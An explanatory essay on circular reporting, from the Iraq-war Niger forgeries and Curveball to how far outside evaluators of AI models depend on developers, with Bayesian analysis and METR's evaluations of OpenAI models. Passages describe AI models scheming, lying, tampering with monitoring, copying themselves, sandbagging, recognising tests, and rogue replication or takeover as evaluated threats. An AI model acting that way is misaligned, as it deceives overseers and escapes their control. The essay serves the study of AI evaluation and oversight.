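# Circular reporting between AI developers and the outside evaluators they engage

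## Circular reporting in intelligence, and outside evaluation of AI models

Circular reporting, or false confirmation, occurs when information seems to come from several independent sources but in fact comes from one. The term is used in intelligence analysis, although journalists and historians run into the same problem. A second source normally justifies more confidence in a claim, but not if it got the claim from the first. Every later report then repeats any mistake or lie in the original.

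The same problem can arise in AI safety. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish documents about how dangerous their newest AI models are, and outside organisations test many of those models and publish their own findings. The outside organisation usually tests a model the developer supplied, on terms the developer agreed to, and often relies on information only the developer holds, so its findings may be less independent of the developer's than readers naturally assume. Before the Iraq war of 2003, American intelligence agencies made two serious mistakes that show what can happen when readers count reports without asking where each one came from.

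### How one source comes to look like several

Circular reporting takes two basic forms. In one, two reporters share a source without their readers knowing it. For example, spy services in two countries may each pass on what "a well-placed official" told them. An analyst who receives both reports will count two officials unless somebody reveals that they are the same person, even if each report is an honest and accurate account of what the official said.

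In the other form, a claim returns to the person who first made it and appears to be new information. This happened to the American writer Alex Haley while he was researching *Roots*, his 1976 book about his family. He had grown up hearing that his first ancestor in America was Kunta Kinte, whom slavers seized near the Gambia River while he was out gathering wood. Haley travelled to the Gambia and told this story to a group of local experts, who then looked for a griot, a keeper of oral history, who could confirm it. In the village of Juffure, a man named Kebba Fofana told him much the same story. Researchers later found that Fofana was not a true griot and had retold what Haley had told the experts. This could have happened without anyone meaning to deceive, because the experts already knew the story when they went looking for someone to confirm it.

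An analyst can uncover a shared source by asking each reporter where the information came from. A loop is harder to detect, because the last person in it may name himself as the source, and the analyst can detect it only by establishing who told whom, and when.

### The Niger uranium documents

In late 2001 Italy's military intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. The CIA circulated the first report inside the US government on 15 October. A fuller one followed on 5 February 2002, with what the Italians described as the exact text of an agreement for 500 tons a year of yellowcake, a concentrated uranium ore that needs further processing before use in a reactor or a bomb. The Italians supplied three such reports in all.

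The added detail impressed analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, but not those at the State Department. The State Department analysts pointed out that a French-led consortium ran Niger's mines, and they thought Iraq was unlikely to risk a deal in which it was bound to be caught. One of them asked whether the source could take a polygraph test. A CIA analyst who also asked about the source was told only that it was very credible. None of these analysts had yet examined the agreement itself.

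One part of the story did check out. The Italian reports mentioned a trip to Niger by Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican, and according to separate reporting from 1999, he was planning one. This supported the claim that an Iraqi had gone to Niger, which nobody now disputes. But the match was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a forger who knew about the trip would naturally have included it.

The claim then spread. On 12 February 2002 the DIA produced a paper that presented the sale as fact in its title but did not assess the credibility of the source. Vice President Dick Cheney read it and asked the CIA for its analysis. The CIA replied, correctly, that all of the information on the supposed contract came from one foreign service, and added that crucial details were missing. The claim later circulated without the caveat that it had a single source. In September the British government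 published a dossier stating that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies on Iraq's weapons, repeated the Niger story. On 9 October an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a bundle of documents about the sale, which appeared to be the written proof that analysts had lacked. By January 2003, when President George W. Bush told Congress what the British had learned about uranium from Africa, a reader could have listed Italian, American and British sources for the claim.

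The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, examined the documents and at once recognised them as forgeries. The letterheads and signatures were wrong, and one page dated a meeting to Wednesday 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the documents were forged, and the CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The CIA also concluded that the three original Italian reports rested on the same forged papers, and it withdrew them in April. The bundle from Rome was therefore the material behind the earlier reports, not a second source.

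The Americans could have found this out months earlier. CIA officers received the documents in October 2002 but neither kept copies nor sent any to headquarters, and the agency's weapons analysts obtained them only after State Department analysts had warned that they looked doubtful. The US Senate Intelligence Committee faulted the CIA for the delay. But in the *Niger Conclusions* of its 2004 inquiry, the committee judged that, until analysts received the forged documents, it was reasonable for them to think that Iraq might be seeking uranium. On that view, analysts may rely on a weak source when they have nothing better, but they must trace it once they can.

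The British claim is harder to classify. *Inquiry says British Iraq intelligence "seriously flawed"*, in the Northern Nevada Business Weekly, reported that Lord Butler's 2004 British inquiry found the claim came from several sources and did not depend on the forgeries. *The search for WMD*, from a later British inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, set Butler's verdict beside the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion. The group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It found a single offer of uranium to Baghdad, which the Iraqis had turned down because of sanctions. The claim may be false even if Butler is right about the sources, since independent sources can be wrong. But in 2003 an outside reader could not tell whether the British dossier was a separate report or repeated the Italian ones, whereas Butler could form a view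 because he had seen the intelligence.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The same Estimate stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, based mainly on the claim that Iraq had put laboratories on trucks and railway wagons to keep them away from inspectors. That claim came overwhelmingly from one man, code-named Curveball. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, drawing on a presidential commission's findings, described him as an Iraqi chemical engineer who had defected. Germany's intelligence service, the BND, controlled him and would not let the CIA question him. It passed what he said to the DIA, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

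American assessments became more confident as the reports came in. In December 2000 analysts wrote that a single source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that production was continuing. A year later the Estimate treated the weapons as a fact rather than a possibility, and it attributed its claim about the mobile laboratories to multiple sources, of whom there were four.

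| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What became of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA interviewed him in March 2004, judged him a fabricator and withdrew his reporting |
| A second asylum seeker | One, in June 2001 | He contradicted his own account in October 2003; the DIA had still not withdrawn the report in 2005 |
| A source from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group | One | The DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but left his report in circulation |
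| A source of another foreign service | One | The service refused to tell the Americans who the source was |

As far as anyone has shown, the minor sources were not repeating Curveball. After the war, the CIA looked for a link between him and the Iraqi National Congress and found none. The minor sources proved unreliable for separate reasons, and they made a judgment that depended on one man look better supported than it was.

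The agreement among allied intelligence services came closer to true circular reporting. A CIA memorandum of December 2002 defended Curveball partly by saying that several of those services had also judged him credible. As far as the CIA could establish, they were judging the same man's statements. One declined to give details of any source of its own that might support him. Another, which also received his reports, had told the CIA in April 2002 that it was inclined to believe much of what he reported but that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator.

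The memorandum followed a heated meeting at the CIA on 19 December. A weapons analyst argued that Curveball's information was detailed and technically accurate and that another source supported it. An officer from the agency's spying side replied that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to the places he described, and that he could have taken some of his knowledge from published material. Her objection comes close to defining corroboration as evidence that supports a claim and could have come out differently if the claim were false, regardless of what the first source said. The location of the buildings did not meet that standard, because they would have been where Curveball said they were whether or not anyone was making anthrax inside.

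Satellite images did provide the right kind of evidence, and it contradicted his account. They showed a wall across the path he said the trucks used to drive in and out. Analysts dismissed the wall, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. Once they allowed that explanation, almost no image could have counted against the claim.

After the invasion, American-led forces found two trailers, which the CIA presented in May 2003 as probable mobile weapons plants. Officials showed photographs of them to Curveball, who picked out parts resembling those he had described. This was circular, because the trailers seemed to support Curveball's account while his identification of the parts supported the CIA's view of the trailers. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly designed to produce hydrogen.

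Curveball, whose real name is Rafid Ahmed Alwan, was the main source on biological weapons for Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003 (National Security Archive, 2007). Travel records later placed him outside Iraq in 1998, when he was supposed to have been present at a fatal accident at a weapons site. How much of the error began with him is disputed. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, five senior BND officials insisted that he had never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them, and that they had warned the Americans of this. If they are right, the claim became stronger as it passed from Germany to Washington, and readers there believed the stronger version was his.

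### Why analysts missed it

Intelligence services hide the identity of their sources because exposure can get people killed, but this also makes repetition hard to tell from corroboration. Someone reading ten CIA reports usually could not tell whether they came from one source or ten. Daily briefings to senior officials made this worse because they repeatedly cited the same few sources under new headlines.

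No one had the job of following a claim from start to finish. The DIA officers who distributed Curveball's reports thought their job was to pass them on and that the analysts should decide whether he was telling the truth. The analysts could check whether his account was consistent and technically possible, but they could not question him. In the autumn of 2002, a BND representative warned a senior CIA officer over lunch that Curveball might be making up his story. The officer passed the warning on but did not think it mattered much, because he wrongly assumed that the analysts had plenty of other evidence. The people who most doubted Curveball did not know how much depended on him.

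In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice that the Iraqi National Congress source was a fabricator, but it did not attach the notice to his report, and analysts were using the report again by July. The agencies had no record linking each finished assessment to its sources, so when a source was discredited they could not easily work out which conclusions to revisit. Curveball's reports of mobile biological laboratories also reassured some analysts who had wondered whether Iraq held large stocks of chemical weapons, so his claims ended up supporting a judgment outside his own subject. US agencies have since tightened their rules for describing sources.

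### What AI developers claim, and who tests it

In AI, the first report comes from the developer, the company that trains the model. It is usually a system card, a document the developer publishes with a new model. A system card gives the results of the developer's own tests, which check, for instance, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it deceives its users. It often summarises outside evaluators' work as well. Developers generally compare the results with danger thresholds in safety policies they wrote themselves. Some also issue risk reports, which are longer arguments about how dangerous their models are, and sometimes keep a fuller version private.

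"Low risk" can mean more than one thing in these documents. A developer may argue that its model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. As models improve, that argument becomes harder to make, and the developer may instead concede the capability and argue that the model has no tendency to misuse it, or that the company's monitoring would catch any attempt. An outsider with access to the model can test its abilities directly, but it is harder for them to check how well the monitoring works, because the logs, the training records and the staff who know about them are all inside the company.

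An outside evaluator is any organisation other than the developer, paid or unpaid, that tests the model or reviews the developer's argument that the model is safe. The same few evaluators appear repeatedly.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies how much a model can do without human help. Its staff give the model software and research tasks and estimate how long a skilled person would need for each. They use the results to calculate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR also reviews developers' risk reports.

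Apollo Research, founded in London, tests AI models for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge of it. In a typical test, researchers give the model a goal and leave files in its working environment showing that its operators want something different or plan to replace it. They then watch whether it lies, tampers with the monitoring or tries to copy itself elsewhere.

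SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, tests AI models' knowledge of biology. Its questions resemble practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed, because that know-how is harder to get from a textbook and matters more to someone trying to make a weapon. Governments also have evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce. Private firms offer specialised tests, particularly of hacking ability.

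These evaluators need the developer's permission because, before release, a model exists only on computers that the developer controls. They may still need it after release, because the public version comes with safeguards. If that version refuses a question about a dangerous virus, the evaluator learns little about what the model knows, so a proper test may require a version without the safeguards, which the developer does not sell. The evaluator may also want to read the model's intermediate reasoning, which companies often hide from customers, or to run more tests than ordinary accounts allow. Someone who probes a model without permission may lose their account or face a legal threat. The exception is models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with enough computing power can download and test those models.

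Writers on AI testing classify testers by their relation to the developer. The first party is the developer testing its own model. A second party is an outsider that the developer has engaged under contract. A third party is independent of the developer, chooses its own questions and publishes without the developer's consent. But companies and reporters often call any outside evaluator a third party.

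METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio fit none of these descriptions exactly. They are separate organisations with their own methods and reputations, as one would want from a third party. But they resemble contractors in that they examine unreleased models by agreement with the developer, often under a duty of confidentiality. A university researcher who tests a model through an ordinary subscription has far more freedom, but sees only what every other customer sees. At present, evaluators tend to give up some independence in exchange for deeper access, although in 2026 developers have allowed a few to work inside their companies.

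In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics how the state should approach the most advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which takes "trust but verify" as its motto, finds that the industry has not settled on norms for disclosure and that important areas remain opaque. Among other remedies, it recommends safe harbors that legally protect third-party evaluators who test models in good faith. The group expects this protection to bring out information beyond what developers choose to disclose. Drawing on case studies of consumer products and the energy industry, the report also concludes that regulators should draw on a company's expertise while keeping a robust way to check its safety claims independently. A safe harbor would help a researcher who tests a model through a subscription, but it would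 not by itself give anyone access to an unreleased model or a company's monitoring logs.

Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

In one respect, these evaluators are much better placed than the analysts who relied on Curveball, because they can usually question the model themselves and run tests of their own design, whose results could embarrass the developer. But they may have only the developer's word for much of what they need to know, such as how the company trained the model and whether its monitoring works. Suppose a developer publishes a risk report concluding that its new model poses a low risk. An evaluator then runs some tests, reads the company's answers to its questions, and publishes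 a review that agrees. That review may partly repeat the developer's report rather than independently confirm it.

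## How much a second report adds when it depends on the first

Most outside evaluations fall between a copy of the developer's verdict and a separate experiment. Probability theory provides a way to calculate how much such a partly dependent report adds, and the amount is different when the evaluator disagrees with the developer than when it agrees.

### Likelihood ratios

Suppose a reader initially thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the developer then tests it. If the model is safe, the developer will say so with probability 0.9. If it is unsafe, the developer will still call it safe with probability 0.3, perhaps because its tests missed the problem. These figures are invented, and real verdicts are seldom a plain "safe" or "unsafe", but the reasoning works the same way with other numbers.

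The developer says "safe". The probability of this report is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, so the report is three times as probable if the claim is true. This ratio of 3 is called the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given evidence, the reader multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

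Now suppose an outside evaluator, as accurate as the developer, tests the model without relying on the developer and also says "safe". The reader multiplies by 3 again, and the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. If the evaluator had copied the developer instead, it would have said "safe" whether or not the model was safe. Its report would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader should stay at 75%.

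The calculation requires the two verdicts to be conditionally independent. Among safe models, the developer's verdict must make no difference to the evaluator's chance of saying "safe", and the same must hold among unsafe models. Good testers will still tend to agree, because they are examining the same model. Before anyone reports, the evaluator has a 60% chance of saying "safe". Once the developer has said "safe", that chance rises to 75%, even if the two organisations have never communicated, because the developer's verdict is evidence that the model is safe. Conditional independence can fail without any copying if both organisations use a test that the same unsafe models tend to pass, because they will then make the same mistakes.

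An evaluator might instead echo the developer half the time and otherwise run its own tests. If the developer has called a safe model safe, the evaluator agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If the developer has called an unsafe model safe, it agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.65, or about 1.46, so the reader's confidence that the model is safe rises from 75% to about 81%. This increase is less than half of the 15 points that a fully independent evaluator would add, even though this one runs its own tests half the time.

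An evaluator that always runs its own tests can end up with the same 81% if readers cannot tell that it does, because a reader who thinks it equally likely that the evaluator copied or tested for itself has to do the same calculation. An evaluator can therefore make its agreement more convincing by showing how it tested the model, without changing the tests.

### Why an objection keeps its force

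Suppose instead that the half-echoing evaluator says "unsafe" after the developer has said "safe". The probability of this is 0.05 if the model is safe and 0.35 if it is not, so the objection is seven times as likely if the model is unsafe. For a fully independent evaluator the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7, which have the same ratio. In both cases the reader's confidence that the model is safe should drop from 75% to 30%. The two objections are equally strong evidence because an echo never contradicts the developer, so the half-echoing evaluator's objection must come from the half of cases in which it did its own tests.

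| How often the evaluator echoes the developer | Reader's confidence that the model is safe if the evaluator agrees | Reader's confidence if it objects | Chance that it objects to an unsafe model the developer called safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| A quarter of the time | 85% | 30% | 53% |
| Half the time | 81% | 30% | 35% |
| Three quarters of the time | 78% | 30% | 18% |
| Always | 75% | It never objects | 0% |

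An evaluator that depends on the developer's report catches fewer unsafe models. Of 100 unsafe models that the developer had passed, an independent evaluator would flag 70, while one that repeats the developer's verdict half the time would flag 35. The objections it does raise still deserve full weight, even if it is close to the developer. An objection deserves even more weight when it comes from an evaluator that objects only when the evidence is overwhelming.

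This holds only if the objection comes from real testing. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student, Chad, who rolls a die before each question in a logic exam. If he rolls a six, he writes the opposite of his reliable classmate Beth's answer. Otherwise, he copies it. Chad will be right more often than not, and nobody can be sure in advance that he will agree with Beth. But anyone who already knows Beth's answer learns nothing from Chad's except whether he rolled a six. Likewise, if an evaluator objected now and then merely to look independent, neither its objections nor its agreement would add any evidence.

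### Many experts with the same errors

Evaluators also produce estimates, such as METR's time horizons, and readers may want to average several of them. Averaging helps because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel, but it does not remove errors that the estimates share.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. They paid special attention to errors that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In the simplest case, all *n* experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the same correlation *r*, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The variance of the average, a measure of how far it is likely to stray from the truth, is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*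 times the variance of a single expert's estimate. With independent experts it would be 1/*n* times. The group is therefore worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts.

With *r* at 0.5, five experts are worth about 1.67 independent ones. The second expert adds a third of an independent expert, and the fifth adds less than a tenth. As more experts join, the group's worth approaches a limit of 1/*r*, which here is two independent experts. Clemen and Winkler found more generally that the value of each added source can fall very rapidly when sources are dependent.

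In the formula, *r* is the correlation between the experts' errors. Competent experts' estimates will rise and fall together anyway, since a more capable model should get a higher figure from all of them. Estimating *r* requires comparing past estimates with the right answers, which is feasible for weather forecasts but much harder for the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. The formula is more useful as a warning than as a way to score real evaluators. If five teams all wrongly assume that a model is trying its best on their tests, a sixth team with the same assumption will hardly help.

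### Followers who would have noticed a mistake

Philosophers met the same problem when they asked when a layperson who hears experts disagree may side with the larger group. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that the number of people on each side can mislead by itself, and gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already considered the guru's opinion should not change their view at all on learning that one follower, or a thousand, share it. Goldman added that this holds even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since each is right when he is right and wrong when he is wrong.

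His proof uses the likelihood ratios above and covers more than blind followers. A follower who backs the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, still adds nothing if that chance is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman called such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". An evaluator's agreement with a developer therefore adds evidence only if the evaluator is more likely to agree when the developer is right than when the developer is wrong, and having sometimes disagreed doesn't show this.

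Goldman described two ways in which a second expert can meet this condition. The expert can reach a conclusion without relying on the first, as a separate eyewitness does, or a scientist who runs a separate experiment. Or the expert can hear the first one's reasons, think of objections that the first never considered, and agree only after finding that the objections fail. An evaluator that reviews a developer's risk report without running any tests could add something in the second way, provided it would have said so if an objection had held.

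Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepted that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but rejected what he called Goldman's "non-independence principle", the claim that dependent opinions add nothing. He argued that the principle is not true in general, that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. He did see some truth behind it, which he explained using economists' work on information cascades, where people follow those who chose before them instead of acting on what they know themselves. But he ended with a qualified defence of going by the number of experts.

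The philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. As Barnett recounts her argument, a person can rely on someone else autonomously, by judging whether the source is reliable and watching for signs of error, or can parrot the source. Lackey agreed that a parrot adds nothing, but she attributed this to the parrot's irrationality, since someone who would repeat anything is not a competent judge. In her view, people who rely on others autonomously do add support, even when their beliefs depend completely on the source.

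Barnett replied that both sides are right about most cases, and that the cases can be settled by asking whether an outsider could have predicted, before hearing the second opinion, that it would match the first. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer but checks it, and has a 50% chance of catching any mistake. Nobody can be certain that he will agree with her, so his agreement counts. If he checks every answer but is known never to change one, his agreement is worth no more than if he had copied her blindly.

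Suppose an evaluator works like the first Chad. It reads the developer's safety case, has a 50% chance of finding the flaw if the model is unsafe, and never objects to a safe model. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2, and raises the reader's confidence that the model is safe from 75% to 86%. If it also raises a false alarm over one safe model in ten, confidence rises only to 84%. Both figures are higher than the 81% from the evaluator that ran its own tests half the time, although this reviewer ran no tests and started from the developer's own document. But its chance of finding a flaw depends on whether the flaw would be visible in that document.

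Lackey's hardest case is a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answer without checking it, but only after deciding that she is reliable. His agreement seems to count for something. Barnett answers that Chad's favourable judgment of Beth is evidence, but his copying is not. His opinion of her would be just as useful if he fell ill and missed the exam. Similarly, an evaluator that has inspected a developer's testing department and found it competent has given readers a reason to trust the developer, but it gives them no further reason by endorsing each new result unchecked.

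Goldman's theorem holds for the followers it describes, but on this account a reviewer who could have caught an error is not such a follower. The disagreement is largely about how many real experts resemble the guru's followers. Whether the second expert in a particular case resembles them is a factual question about what that expert did.

### Whether readers discount a shared source

Readers who treat copies as independent reports can become far too confident. If someone hears "safe" from the developer and then from three organisations that copied it, and counts these as four separate reports, they would reach odds of 81 to 1, or almost 99%, when the right figure is still 75%. Psychologists have tested whether people make this mistake.

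*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments, each with 240 American adults in three groups of 80. In one, participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy. The first group read four articles predicting growth, each citing a different expert, and one predicting the opposite. The second group read similar articles, but all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. The third read only one optimistic and one pessimistic article. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

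Compared with people who read a single optimistic article, those who read four different experts gave ratings 15 points higher on average, and those who read the same expert four times gave ratings 13 points higher. The two-point difference was not statistically significant. Inattention does not explain this, because participants were generally good at recognising which experts the articles cited, and the result was the same among those who identified every expert correctly.

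It is sensible to give repetition some weight because journalists choose whom to quote, and four of them choosing the same economist might mean that he is good, which is Lackey's point about vetting a source. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the journalists with students, who had no expertise, writing essays about a Swedish tax proposal. All the favourable essays contained the same six facts. The gains were 12 points for different sources and 11 for a repeated one. In another version, participants had to recall the sources before giving their ratings, and the gains were 14 and 11. That version did show a partial discount for the repeated source once the researchers removed the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings.

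Before people read anything, the researchers also asked them which kind of agreement was more believable. Half chose agreement between articles with different sources, 16% chose articles with the same source, and a third saw no difference. Even the half who chose different sources then rated the claim 14 points higher after reading articles that shared a source, compared with 20 points higher after reading articles with different sources. The six-point gap was not statistically significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

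The last experiment, about a bear that students claimed to have seen on a school campus, had a different result. Four different witnesses raised belief by 23 points, whereas four articles citing the same witness raised it by only 4, which was not clearly different from zero. People seem to understand that four articles repeating one witness's account are evidence of only one sighting. Yousif and colleagues suggested that the mistake is strongest when the truth is hard to know, as with economic forecasts. Whether an AI model is safe seems hard to know in the same way.

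Other researchers have disputed how general the effect is. In a 2019 experiment by Hugo Mercier and Helena Miton, people gave less weight to friends' opinions of a restaurant when the friends shared a source. But in *Social influence and informational independence*, Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy (2020) pointed out that the comparison was flawed, because the friends with a shared source said that someone called Peter had told them about the restaurant, while the others just gave their opinions. Participants may have given the first group's opinions less weight because they were hearsay.

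Sulik and colleagues recruited 200 Americans for a cleaner test that needed little reading. Participants estimated a candidate's chance of winning a local election, saw five cartoon townspeople who had watched the television news and disagreed with them, and then estimated again. In one version, the townspeople had watched four different channels between them. In the other, four of the five had watched the same channel. Participants moved towards the townspeople's view by about the same amount in both versions. It made no difference whether the townspeople had chosen their channels or been assigned them at random.

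Repetition does seem to lose its effect eventually. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten mock social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops, and one against. After four favourable posts, people's confidence differed little whether the posts cited different experts or the same one. Over the next six, confidence kept rising among people who saw new experts and levelled off among those who kept seeing the same one. The researchers analysed the answers of 132 people, then found a similar pattern among 146 others who saw posts against the crops. Both experiments covered only this topic, on which most people have no strong views.

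People also differ in how much they value independent sources. Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, asked 78 American adults to judge 60 real-world claims each and found that most were insensitive to whether a consensus was independent. According to Connor Desai and colleagues, only 23% consistently favoured the independent kind. Earlier work had suggested that independence matters more to people when its relevance is clear. Alister, Perfors and Ransom (2022) reported this effect in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, and a separate study by Connor Desai in the same year found a preference for independent sources only when the researchers strongly emphasised the independence.

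None of these experiments involved safety reports, and the participants were members of the public with little at stake. But someone following the release of an AI model usually sees two or three verdicts rather than ten, and people discounted repetition least in that range. Professional training doesn't reliably prevent the error either, as the Curveball case showed. Readers are more likely to weigh the reports correctly if someone states plainly who relied on whom and why it matters.

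### Four kinds of independence

The arithmetic uses a single quantity for dependence, but an evaluator can depend on a developer in several ways, and removing one may not affect the others.

An evaluator has independent data when it makes its own observations, as a team does when it runs the model itself, at least for what it measures. A team that reads the developer's test results lacks this independence, and if the developer recorded them wrongly, even a brilliant and careful reviewer may reason from false figures.

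An evaluator has independence of method when its way of testing does not share the developer's blind spots. Barnett illustrates this with people who can tell a chicken's sex at a glance. One woman judges by its head movements, and millions of others judge by its strut. Both rules are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If she says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two equally likely. Even if the millions never copied one another, their verdicts count as one because they all used the same rule. Real tests are easier to misapply, so an evaluator that repeats a developer's test can still catch mistakes in how the developer ran it, but it won't learn whether the test measures the danger in question.

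An evaluator has independence of interest if it does not stand to gain from a particular answer. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove that money biased anyone's judgment, since companies may pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. But an interest could make an evaluator's agreement weaker evidence even if its data and methods were its own. Suppose that pressure to please raises its chance of passing an unsafe model from 0.3 to 0.6, and of passing a safe one from 0.9 to 0.95. Its agreement would then bring the reader's confidence that the model is safe to about 83% instead of 90%.

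Independence of publication means that the evaluator can release its findings whether or not the developer likes them. In the example, an objection has sevenfold force only if readers hear it. If several evaluators tested a model and only those that agreed with the developer could publish, readers would see a consensus that did not exist, even if every test was independent.

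## Conclusions that rest on what the developer tells the evaluator

Even an evaluator with independent data must make assumptions that its tests cannot confirm before it can call a model low-risk. For example, it must assume that the model was trying its best and that a better set-up would not have raised its score much. Often only the developer knows whether these assumptions hold. METR's evaluations of three OpenAI models show this dependence unusually clearly because METR disclosed what kinds of information OpenAI had given it.

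By OpenAI's account, METR evaluated GPT-5, released in August 2025, for three weeks and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for OpenAI's earlier model o3. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, to survive and spread without human help, or to be able to sabotage AI development or seriously mislead its testers. An automated monitor checked 789 test runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly to hide an ability). But METR's staff read some of the model's reasoning and found that it sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and once named the exact task.

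METR thought that a sufficiently capable model could have deliberately undermined these tests, so it also sent OpenAI a list of questions about how OpenAI had trained the model and what else the company knew. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the results were not misleading. METR used the same approach three months later and published more detail.

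### How METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming jobs, in November 2025. METR spent two weeks evaluating it and considered two dangers. One was that AI would speed up AI research more than tenfold or otherwise set off a runaway acceleration. The other was "rogue replication", in which a model acquires the money and computers to keep itself running and evades attempts to shut it down. Both could happen inside a company before it releases anything, so METR considered the models OpenAI might build over the next six months as well as this one.

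METR first gave the model 170 tasks from three collections. Ninety came from HCAST, which covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. Others came from RE-Bench, which contains harder AI research problems that require experiments, and from a collection of short software tasks useful mainly for measuring models from before 2023. METR then fitted a curve relating the model's success rate to the time each task takes a person, which it knew mostly from timing human contractors. This gave a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 30 minutes. Both figures were slightly above GPT-5's and in line with the long-term trend.

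METR then projected the trend forward by resampling its data many times, each time drawing a plausible horizon for this model and a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models. Because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in private use 60 days earlier, METR started the growth from that earlier date. It took the 97.5th percentile of the results as its worst case, which was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other ways of extrapolating would also give less than 20 hours. The projection assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

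METR judged that a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for either danger. A tenfold speed-up would require handing nearly all engineering to AI with little supervision, because checking and correcting the AI's code probably takes more than a tenth of the time it takes to write it, at least in some areas. A model that failed half of its 20-hour tasks would be too unreliable for that. METR had also found that AI agents do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from on-trend OpenAI models in the next six months was very low.

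METR did not assess whether the model was aligned or how people might misuse it. It also left out general sabotage inside the company, partly because a convincing assessment might need much deeper collaboration with the developer. It had covered such sabotage for GPT-5.

### What OpenAI supplied

METR sent OpenAI its questions on 5 November, the day after it first got access to a version of the model. OpenAI answered the most critical ones on 10 November, and METR gave the company a draft report four days later. METR published a summary of the answers, which it calls developer assurances, and stated that it had assumed they were true without independently verifying them.

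| Premise | Source | How far METR could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model completes half of the tasks that take people 2 hours 42 minutes | METR's tests | METR recalculated the figure in several ways |
| Time horizons will keep growing at about their past rate | METR's data on earlier models | METR had several years of data but had been making forecasts for only about eight months |
| A 20-hour horizon would not enable either danger | METR's judgment | METR compared it with how earlier models performed in real use |
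| Nobody artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities | OpenAI | Indirectly, from the trend, other benchmarks and the model's reasoning |
| OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | OpenAI | Only by reading the reasoning itself |
| OpenAI had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI | METR tried two other set-ups, and both seemed to do worse |
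| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | OpenAI | No direct check |
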